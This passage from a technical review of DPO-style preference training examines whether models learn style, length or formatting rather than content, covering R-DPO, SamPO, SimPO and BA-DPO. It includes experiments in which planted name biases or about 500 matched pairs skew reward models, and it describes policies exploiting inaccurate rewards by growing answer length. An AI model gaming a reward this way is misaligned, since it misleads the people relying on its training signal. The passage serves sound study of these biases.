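The researchers behind *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* acknowledge that they did not intervene on style directly. They considered this impractical in a large, varied dataset, where the relevant features differ between domains and nobody can list them in advance. Instead, they tested whether more writers would help without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and, for each prompt, paired responses from two different tiers, with the higher tier's response as chosen. The table gives the average gain in points over seven benchmarks:

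| Model trained | Average of single pairs | Best single pair | Nine models | Original data with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Three of the four models did better with nine writers than with an average pair, but two of the four did better with the best single pair than with all nine. Much of the gain came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9 points on IFEval but lost 3 on GSM8K.

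The nine-model pool also added new models, so its gains may partly reflect better responses. A smaller experiment used seven of the models from the single pairs, so it is a fairer test of diversity. Its gains were 0.79, 1.21, 0.11 and 0.49, at most 0.4 points above the average single pair. Diversity appears to help a little, but most of the gap to the original data remains.

One reason may be that the writer's identity still predicts the label after pooling, even though it is harder to detect. In the nine-model dataset, a policy that could recognise each writer's tier would get every label right, but it would have to learn nine sets of habits instead of two.

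These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained OLMo 2 7B SFT on a single Qwen 2.5 pair. Its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than with the original OLMo 2 preference data. When the later researchers trained OLMo 2 1B SFT on five other pairs, its average fell by 0.1 points, compared with a gain of 4.8 from the original data. Either the size of the trained model or the choice of writers might explain the difference. None of the five was the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best, in which the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. High learning rates also badly damaged the later researchers' models trained on single pairs, as one would expect if a pair's useful signal runs out before its stylistic one.

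### Is the signal in the first few words?

The useful differences in preference data also seem to be concentrated early in the responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models on only the opening portion of each response. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval of 21.5% before training and 24.9% after DPO on full responses. It reached 25.2% when trained on the first half of each response and 24.9% on the first 40%. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, no improvement over the original model.

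Reward models showed a similar pattern. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, their average accuracy was 88% with full responses and 71% with only the first tenth of each response. For truthfulness, accuracy was 85% with full responses, 81% with the first fifth and 64% with the first tenth.

The first tenth of a response rarely contains a complete argument, but it can contain the most important content, so the models were not necessarily judging by style. In Qi and colleagues' example, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and each response answers it in the first sentence. A refusal is also usually obvious from its first words. But a cheerful greeting or a bold heading comes early too, and may be enough to identify which model wrote the response.

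Truncation also preserved relative length, because it kept the same share of each response rather than a fixed number of tokens. A response twice as long as the other in its pair stayed twice as long, so a model could learn a preference for longer or shorter answers almost as well from the truncated data as from the full data.

Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained model with its reference policy token by token and found that the two differed most at the start of a response. This is partly expected, because a shared opening narrows what either model is likely to write next. Letting the DPO model write the opening and the reference policy write the rest gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than blending the two models throughout. The opening evidently steers the rest of the answer, but it could do so through content, such as committing to the right cause of the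 Moon's phases, or through style, such as starting a bulleted list. Separating these effects would require openings of equal length that give the same answer in different styles, and others that give different answers in the same style.

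## Does DPO make answers longer, and does correcting for length help?

Length is easier to measure than tone or layout, so it is a good feature on which to test the suspicion that DPO learns style. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, carried out what they believe was the first study of it. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts, both with human labels, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The chosen responses in these datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones:

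| Dataset | Chosen: mean tokens (median) | Rejected: mean tokens (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 79.6 (57) | 75.7 (51) |
| Summaries | 37.9 (36) | 35.2 (34) |

The preferred and rejected responses differed in length by 5% to 8%, but after DPO the models' answers were about twice as long on average as either, and many were well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. Similarly, Geng and colleagues' model wrote 81 headings per answer after training on pairs that differed by one heading. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

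DPO doesn't always make answers longer. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, ran DPO on four starting models and measured the length of their answers to AlpacaEval prompts. Two of the models had gone through only basic SFT. DPO on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models, made their answers 62% and 46% longer. The other two were finished chat models, trained with DPO on their own responses, which a reward model had ranked. One model's answers became 8% longer and the other's 2% shorter. For the Mistral models, Meng and colleagues report a strong length bias in UltraFeedback, but similar lengths between the responses in the model's own pairs. That fits the results, although the starting models also differed.

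### Why the answers grow

DPO can make answers longer partly because the chosen response is often the longer one. A model finishes an answer by producing an end marker. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, training makes the model less likely to stop where the rejected response stopped and more likely to write a response that continues past that point. Over many such pairs, the model can learn to stop later.

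The other part is arithmetic. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer response has more terms. Suppose β is 0.1 and training changes the log-probability of every token in both responses by the same small amount:

| Tokens in chosen response | Tokens in rejected response | Change per token | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 300 | 100 | +0.02 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
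| 100 | 300 | +0.02 | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 100 | −0.02 | −0.4 | 0.91 |

In the second row, the log-ratio is 6 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one. The loss has fallen, although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better.

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long chosen responses and underestimates that of short ones. They regard this as a flaw in the algorithm, separate from any bias in the data. The last row of the table shows that the argument holds only if training has made tokens more likely on average. DPO often makes both responses less likely, in which case the longer one gets the smaller reward.

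The flaw also needs help from the data. If every token's log-probability changes by δ, the slope of the average loss at the start of training is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\delta} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|y_w| - |y_l|\big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The slope is zero if chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. So at the start, summing over tokens amplifies a length difference that is already in the data, but doesn't create one.

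Lu and colleagues tested their idea by taking two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was longer and one in which it was shorter, and training Tulu 2 13B on each. The model's average over five benchmarks was 49.7 before training, 51.0 after training on the first set and 40.6 after training on the second. Accuracy on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 37% to 6% with the second set. They take the drop as a sign that DPO undervalued good short responses. But the model may instead have learned to write very short answers, just as it learns to write long ones from the first set.

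Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the datasets' own responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policies wrote. They conclude that the implicit reward is inaccurate on text unlike the training data and that the policy exploits this, as policies do with reward models in RLHF.

Some of that correlation would appear even without a preference for length. When a policy samples its own next token, the expected log-ratio of that token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the total tends to grow with length. At an average of 0.02 per token, a 100-token answer would have an expected log-ratio of 2 and a 300-token answer one of 6. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about why answers doubled in length.

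### R-DPO: a penalty for length

Park and colleagues' correction, usually called R-DPO, starts by subtracting a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The earlier derivation goes through with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. Solving for the reward that explains the labels gives

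$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The partition function cancels as before, and the loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m_\theta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The plus sign in the paper is correct, and Meng and colleagues print the same one, although it appears to reward long chosen responses. The added term attributes part of the preference label to length, which leaves less for the policy to fit. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term is 1, and the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. A minus sign would reverse these effects and encourage longer answers.

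If α is too large, the length correction can reverse a preference. If 88% of labellers prefer a response, the loss is lowest when the total inside the logistic function is about 2. With α = 0.01, the length term adds 1 to that total when the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, so the best margin is 1. When it is 300 tokens longer, the term adds 3, so the best margin is −1 and the policy learns to favour the response that most labellers rejected.

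In Park and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length. When GPT-4 compared these answers with the datasets' chosen responses, their win rate rose slightly on conversations and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Park and colleagues also report gains of nearly 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries over plain DPO at the same answer length. But to get answers that short from plain DPO, they had to raise β to 0.5, which holds back everything the model learns. The comparison therefore shows that a length penalty is a better way to shorten answers than a large β.

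In Park and colleagues' experiment on the conversations, plain DPO nearly doubled the SFT model's answer length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the length penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two epochs and ended higher than plain DPO's, at almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly learned to write more and then failed to pick up subtler features. The penalised model's win is more impressive when the judge favours longer answers. This is some of the more direct evidence that DPO can learn style first, although it comes from one small model on one dataset.

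### Sampling and averaging tokens

Another approach is to stop longer responses from contributing more terms. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, draws the same number of tokens at random from each response and adds up only their log-ratios:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

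The samples $S_w$ and $S_l$ each contain as many tokens as the shorter response. If the responses have 300 and 100 tokens and the change is 0.02 for every token, both sums are 2 and the margin is zero.

Length-normalised DPO keeps every token and divides by the length. If $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, its margin is

$$m_{\text{LN}} = \beta\left(\frac{\rho_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

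Both averages are 0.02 in the example, so the margin is again zero. Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, uses a β of 5 for most models, which amounts to about 0.017 per token for a 300-token response. In ordinary DPO, subtracting the reference log-probability removes the handicap that long responses have before training, but the changes during training still add up token by token. The paper's description of ordinary DPO as "inherently length-normalized" is therefore at best half true.

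Averaging the log-ratio over tokens loses part of DPO's original justification. For the same implicit reward, a 300-token response needs three times the total log-ratio of a 100-token one, so the policy moves further from the reference model on long responses than it would under the KL-regularised solution.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), Meng and colleagues' method, also averages over tokens but drops the reference policy. Its loss is

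$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where γ is a positive target that the difference in average log-probability, times β, should exceed. Without a reference, SimPO needs about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. It also has no explicit term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data for that.

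None of these three methods changes the labels, so if labellers prefer long responses, the policy can still learn to write longer ones. Only R-DPO's penalty acts directly on that preference.

### Length-controlled win rates

An ordinary win rate would be a misleading measure of these corrections, because the judge may itself favour long answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Its length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's choices, with a term for the difference in length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) explains that removing this term gives the length-controlled win rate, which agrees better with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons, so its log-odds of winning are zero, and the regression estimates that its longer answers added 0.4 to them. Removing the 0.4 leaves log-odds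 of −0.4 and a win rate of about 40%.

In an updated experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues' DPO and SimPO models both had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but the DPO model's answers were longer, averaging 2,000 characters compared with 1,777 for SimPO. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO.

The adjustment removes the advantage of longer answers regardless of why they win, so if they win because they contain more correct information, it removes the credit for that too. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes later work that splits the win rate into a part independent of length and a part that reflects the amount of information. That work found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. It also introduced a benchmark that compares answers of similar length, so it doesn't rely on a regression.

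### Do the corrections preserve quality?

Meng and colleagues' main results give the length-controlled win rate, with the average number of characters in brackets:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, basic SFT | 8.4% (914) | 15.1% (1,477) | 17.4% (1,335) | 21.5% (1,868) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% (1,676) | 26.8% (1,808) | 27.3% (1,784) | 32.1% (2,193) |
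| Llama 3 8B, basic SFT | 6.2% (1,082) | 18.2% (1,585) | 17.6% (1,529) | 22.0% (1,795) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% (1,920) | 40.3% (1,883) | 41.1% (1,854) | 44.7% (1,825) |

SimPO won every comparison, but its answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it involves "minimal length exploitation". Averaging did improve its answers, since without it SimPO's win rate on the first model fell to 11.9% and the answers became longer and more repetitive.

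Adding the same averaging to DPO raised the first model's win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% but lowered that of Mistral 7B Instruct from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues point out that only the first model's training data had a strong length bias. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and reports that only the last beat the starting checkpoint overall.

Lu and colleagues' results favour SamPO. On the UltraFeedback pairs with shorter chosen responses, it scored 49.7, where DPO had fallen to 40.6. On the full dataset, training Tulu 2 13B with SamPO instead of DPO shortened its average answer from 372 tokens to 339 and raised its length-controlled win rate from 15.0% to 17.6%. A version that averaged log-ratios over tokens reached only 14.5%. The gap between this version and SamPO is puzzling because, on average, SamPO's sum equals the mean log-ratio times the length of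 the shorter response.

The human evaluation of SamPO is better evidence about content. Annotators judged a Qwen1.5 72B-based model's answers to 500 to 1,000 difficult prompts in each of three areas as either acceptable or incorrect. In logical reasoning, 70% were acceptable before preference training, 73% after DPO and 84% after SamPO. Such a large gain would be surprising if SamPO had only removed padding.

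Correcting for length can also make answers too short. In the same paper, Pythia 2.8B's answers on Anthropic's conversations averaged 15 tokens after training with SimPO, compared with 250 with DPO. For one prompt, the dataset's chosen response was "I'll give you the links", and the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time. On summaries, where omissions are easier to notice, SimPO won only 33% of the time.

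Shorter answers also do not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 69% to 50% after DPO, 44% after R-DPO and 51% after SimPO. In a later test of SimPO, a lower learning rate avoided most of the drop but also lowered the AlpacaEval score.

More recent tests are less favourable to SimPO. Geng and colleagues used it in place of DPO on their best pair of weak models. Tülu 3 8B's benchmark average was 62.4 with SimPO and 63.4 with DPO, and its AlpacaEval 2 score was 28 with SimPO and 36 with DPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) combines length-normalised DPO with a penalty for changing the total length-normalised probability of the two responses. It reports a better trade-off between answer quality and general benchmarks than plain DPO.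 The penalty is also meant to stop both responses from losing probability, so the gain may have little to do with length.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, ran an independent test on MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 human annotators. The annotators tended to prefer a response that had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. BA-DPO, their own method, adds a term for this inside the logistic function, as R-DPO does, but learns its size during training. The gap in the table is the reward accuracy on held-out pairs that differ in length minus the accuracy on pairs that don't:

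| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B: tokens | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |

SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found with Tulu 2. This can happen because SamPO doesn't remove the annotators' preference for length from the labels. R-DPO removed most of the lengthening, but only after Ferrara and colleagues lowered α from the published value of 0.02 to 0.005. At 0.02, the smaller model's answers fell to 138 tokens and used more Markdown formatting.

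R-DPO's negative gap may not mean that the policy now prefers short responses, although they interpret it that way. Suppose the better response leads by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and annotators add 1 to the longer response's score. When lengths are equal, annotators pick the better response 73% of the time. If lengths differ at random, they pick it 88% of the time when it is longer and 50% when it is shorter, or 69% on average. A policy that always ranked the better response higher and ignored length would therefore have a gap of 0.69 − 0.73 = −0.04, the same as R-DPO's.

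The test doesn't establish the effect on quality, because the reward model that scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers ranked the methods in order of answer length. Its lower scores for R-DPO and BA-DPO could reflect worse answers or just shorter ones.

### When is extra length useful?

Meng and colleagues show two SimPO models' answers to a question about which language people speak in Argentina. One answers in a single sentence. The other adds a list about pronouns, slang and pronunciation, and Meng and colleagues describe this answer as better formatted and more detailed. Somebody planning to study in Buenos Aires might want the list, but the question needs only one word. The list also includes the false claim that Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" as "sh", which is how "ll" and "y" are pronounced there. Extra length can do more harm in arithmetic. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites an experiment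 in which RLHF-trained models wrote needless calculations for trivial problems and got more of them wrong than when they gave short, direct answers.

Preference labels alone can't show which extra length is useful. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every annotator favours long responses to the same degree, the votes are the same whether length makes a response better or the annotators share a bias. Anyone correcting for length therefore has to decide how much of the preference for it to keep, or collect other evidence.

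Deliberately changing an answer's length can provide that evidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, had a language model rewrite maths solutions to be two to three times longer with the same final answer. It then measured how often five reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. Four did worse when the correct solution was the verbose one, with one falling from 81% to 56%, so reward models evidently don't all favour long answers. The fifth rose from 50% to 84%. After the researchers removed the influence of length from that model, it scored about 46% whether or not the correct solution was the verbose one, so it had probably been rewarding length rather than correctness.

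The rewriting prompt also asked for more explanation and context, so the long versions differed in content as well as length. A study of DPO could separate the two effects by taking the correct fourteen-word answer to the Moon question and writing two 76-word versions, one that repeats the same claim and one that adds relevant facts. If DPO raises the implicit reward of both by the same amount, it has learned length, but if only the informative version gains, it has learned something about content. The study could also count the correct, relevant claims in the model's own answers before and after training, then test whether people who read the longer answers understand the Moon's phases any better.

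## What is the evidence that training picks up formatting and other surface features?

The most direct evidence on whether DPO picks up features other than length comes from Ferrara and colleagues, who planted biases unrelated to content in the labels, trained a model with DPO, and compared it with the reference policy. Their test of Markdown with real annotators is less direct because content and formatting vary together in real responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, also used DPO, but their evidence is weaker because they used a reward model as the labeller and had less control over content. A small comparison of annotators from different countries is weaker still. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, report the most striking numbers, but their study tests DPO least directly because they trained a small add-on with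 SimPO.

### Planted preferences for a signature

Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 response pairs from UltraFeedback and added signatures such as "Emily Miller" to most of them. The first names came from published lists of names that signal whether a person is a woman or a man, and Black or white. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs. Each vote depended on the difference in quality between the responses, plus the annotator's own bonus for each kind of name. The average bonus was about 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale for both women's names and Black-coded names.

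In a fifth of the pairs, the two responses were identical except for the name. The response with the woman's name won about 72% of the votes on the pairs that differed in gender. The researchers had balanced the names in the SFT data, so the smaller reference policy had almost no preference of its own. The table gives the probability that each policy assigns to the favoured kind of name when it signs an answer:

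| Policy | Qwen2.5 0.5B: woman's name | Qwen2.5 0.5B: Black-coded name | Llama 3.1 8B: woman's name | Llama 3.1 8B: Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Annotators preferred the favoured name 72% of the time, and the smaller model came to prefer it 96% of the time. The model's preference became so lopsided because β was small, not because DPO exaggerated the labels. A 72% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.95, so in DPO's derivation, with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured name by $e^{9.5}$, or about 13,000. DPO raised those odds from even to about 27 to 1, which means its implicit reward for the name was about a third of what the votes implied.

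The researchers measured the preference by reading the probability of every name in the pool instead of counting signatures in sampled answers, and the two methods can give different results. The smaller reference policy put 52% of its probability on Black-coded names, yet 79% of its signed samples had one. Many Black-coded names start with the same few tokens, and the sampling method discarded unlikely first tokens, which removed many of the white-coded names. A count of bullets or emojis in sampled answers could be misleading for the same reason.

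This experiment shows that DPO can learn an irrelevant feature when the labels reward it, but not that DPO would learn the feature from annotators who care only about content. Moya and colleagues' theory addresses that harder case.

### Can votes separate a bias from a real benefit?

BA-DPO, which stands for Bias-Adjusted DPO, attributes part of each vote to the annotator's bias. Somebody first has to declare the attribute that might be biasing the annotators. Let $\delta$ be 1 for a response that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $b_k$ be annotator $k$'s bias towards it. The loss for one vote is

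$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m_\theta + b_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts the biases along with the policy. If both responses have the attribute or both lack it, the added term is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. When only one has it, the term works like R-DPO's length penalty, so a preference that agrees with the bias affects the policy less than one that goes against it.

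The difficulty, as with length, is that votes can't separate a shared bias from a real benefit. The log-odds of annotator $k$'s vote are $r_w - r_l + b_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the two responses. Add any constant $c$ to the reward of every response with the attribute, and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias:

$$(r_w + c\,\delta_w) - (r_l + c\,\delta_l) + (b_k - c)(\delta_w - \delta_l) = r_w - r_l + b_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)$$

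The log-odds are the same as before. Suppose that two annotators compare versions of the Moon answer with and without bullets. Anna picks the bulleted version 73% of the time and Ben picks it 88% of the time, so their log-odds are 1 and 2. All three rows of this table fit their votes:

| Real value of bullets | Anna's bias | Ben's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |

Ben's bias towards bullets is always 1 more than Anna's, but we can't tell from their votes whether bullets have any real value. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if a chain of shared comparisons links all the annotators, their votes determine every difference between their biases but not the average bias. Votes from people known to be unbiased would help determine that average, but adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't.

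In BA-DPO, the biases start at zero, the policy starts as the reference policy, and the biases have a much higher learning rate. The biases therefore learn most of the shared preference before the policy does, and the policy stays near the reference policy's rate for the attribute. This correction works only if the policy learns more slowly than the biases. In a check with the smaller model using LoRA, which trains only low-rank additions to the weights, BA-DPO removed 93% of the shift towards women's names and 84% of the shift towards Black-coded names. When the policy's learning rate was four times higher, BA-DPO removed only 72% and 55% respectively, although the learned bias for women's names was almost the same.

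In the main experiments, BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of DPO's shift without lowering a reward model's scores for the answers. Its policy also ended closer to the reference policy. A version with a single bias for the whole pool did about as well as one with a separate bias for each annotator. The separate biases matched the planted ones closely, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98, but the policy can't use them because its input doesn't identify the annotator. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to the groups whose votes the policy fits worst, removed at most 18% of the shift. It deals with disagreement between groups, so it can do little about a bias they share.

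The result also depends on declaring every biased attribute. In one run, the researchers declared gender but not race. The probability of a Black-coded name stayed at 0.99, and BA-DPO removed only 28% of the shift towards women's names. The policy had learned to favour names that were both Black-coded and female, so leaving the racial bias uncorrected also preserved most of the gender bias. The same problem could arise if somebody corrected for bullets but not for bold headings.

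If the reference policy's own rate is unacceptable, the trainer can choose another. Ferrara and colleagues took the smaller DPO model's own signed answers and paired each with a copy under a different name. They then trained on every pair in both orders with a fixed offset $b$. The loss for the two orders is

$$-\log \sigma(m_\theta + b) - \log \sigma(-m_\theta - b)$$

which has its minimum at $m_\theta = -b$. The offset therefore sets how far the policy should move away from a name, without any annotators. After some calibration, the probabilities fell from 0.96 and 0.99 to 0.50 and 0.47. An even split is a reasonable target for names, but nobody can say in general how many answers should have bullet points.

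### Markdown with real annotators

Ferrara and colleagues then used MultiPref, the dataset from their length test that has real annotators. When only one response contained Markdown, annotators picked it 73% of the time. This table shows the results of training on these votes. The Markdown rate is the share of answers with any Markdown, after adjusting for length. The gap, as in the length test, is the reward accuracy on held-out pairs that differ in Markdown minus the accuracy on the other held-out pairs.

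| Policy | Qwen2.5 0.5B: Markdown rate | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B: Markdown rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.58 | – | 0.56 | – |
| DPO | 0.62 | 0.066 | 0.57 | 0.067 |
| BA-DPO | 0.59 | 0.004 | 0.54 | 0.033 |

DPO barely changed how often the two models used Markdown. The increases of 0.035 and 0.007 are both smaller than the uncertainty across training runs. But both models predicted the annotators' choices better when only one response had Markdown. Ferrara and colleagues take this as a sign that the implicit reward had become higher for responses with Markdown.

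Both results can be true. The rate counts an answer with one bold word the same as an answer full of headings, so it misses changes in the amount of formatting. The length adjustment also removes any extra Markdown that came with longer answers. The gap comes from scoring responses that other models wrote, so a preference could appear there without much effect on what the policy writes.

However, the gap could also arise because pairs in which only one response has Markdown differ more in quality, which would make the annotators' choices easier to predict from content. BA-DPO closed the gap in the smaller model and halved it in the larger one, although the uncertainty for the larger model is about as big as the gap that remained. The gap therefore depends on something that accompanies Markdown, which could be the markup itself or the better organisation of answers that have it. Pairs of responses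 with the same text, one with Markdown and one without, would help tell these apart.

Length provides the strongest sign in this data that a model learned little besides style. In earlier runs with the 0.5B model, DPO's reward accuracy was 64% on held-out pairs in which one response was clearly longer, but only 52% on the rest. Guessing would give 50%. Pairs of similar length may be harder, since annotators often disagree, but this small model had learned almost nothing that helped it predict their choices on those pairs.

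### Biased judges and formatted answers

Two years earlier, Zhang and colleagues had tested the taste for formatting with matched pairs. They took responses with a feature such as bold text and made copies without it, for 200 pairs per feature. They then asked several judges and reward models to compare the two versions. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win:

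| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM, a reward model | Zephyr 7B, trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 98% | 37.5% |
| List | 75.8% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 55% | 26.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 34.5% | 72% |
| Link | 87.3% | 27% | 58% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 28.5% | 21% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every feature. For Zephyr, Zhang and colleagues compared log-ratios, so the last column shows its implicit reward. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, but it didn't share GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold text or emojis. Zhang and colleagues think this is because UltraFeedback's labels average separate quality ratings, which makes formatting less likely to decide which response is chosen. Chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback did differ less in formatting than those in the other datasets they examined.

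That explanation works for links but not for exclamation marks. Zephyr favoured exclamation marks, though they appeared in about 22.5% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses and 24% of the rejected ones. The sum over tokens might explain part of the pattern, because DPO often makes tokens less likely, and extra asterisks or emojis add tokens whose log-ratios can be negative. An exclamation mark usually replaces a full stop, so it adds no tokens. The paper also gives the same name for Zephyr and its reference policy, which can't be right because every log-ratio would then be zero. The last column is therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that a DPO model doesn't simply copy its judge's formatting preferences.

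Zhang and colleagues also measured how little biased data it takes to influence a reward model. They removed every response with bold text or lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs in which the chosen response had one of these features and the rejected response was a copy without it. When bold-text pairs made up 0.7% of the data (about 500 pairs at most), the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Matched pairs are unusually good at teaching a bias because the two responses differ only in the feature.

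Four of these reward models then labelled data for DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and each reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. All four DPO models used bold text and lists in more of their answers to AlpacaEval prompts than the original model did, including the one trained on labels from the reward model without added bias. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that removing formatted examples from the reward model's data isn't enough to prevent this.

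Lists increased even though that reward model favored them in only 51% of matched pairs, which is almost no preference. Responses with lists can still score higher more often if the better responses to a prompt tend to have them. DPO would then raise the probability of lists through the mean bias that Moya and colleagues describe. But the extra lists might also have appeared where they were useful, and counting lists doesn't show whether the answers improved.

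In a much smaller informal experiment, researchers used DPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B on the choices of annotators from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. Each copy trained on about 600 pairs, all from conversations on neutral topics. The US and UK models differed reliably on only three of 22 measures of style (colons, question marks and variety of vocabulary), and all three differences were small. A classifier for telling the two models' answers apart was right 53% of the time, give or take 10 points. None of the four models matched its own country's opinions reliably better than those of other countries.

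The experiment gives some support to the idea that style changes more easily than opinions. But it compared the DPO models with each other, not with the reference policy, so it would have missed any stylistic change they shared. There was also only one training run per country, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### Looking inside the model

Ferrao and colleagues studied how preference training affects a model's internal features instead of its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector at one layer as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Many of these features respond to something people can recognise, such as flattery or code syntax. The researchers froze Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and trained only a small adapter at layer 12, which could strengthen or weaken these features.

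If $h$ is the internal vector, the adapter computes a number $z_i$ for each feature $i$ and turns it into a steering value $v_i$:

$$z = Wh + c, \qquad v_i = \text{sign}(z_i)\,\max\big(|z_i| - \tau_i,\, 0\big), \qquad h' = h + \text{Decoder}(v)$$

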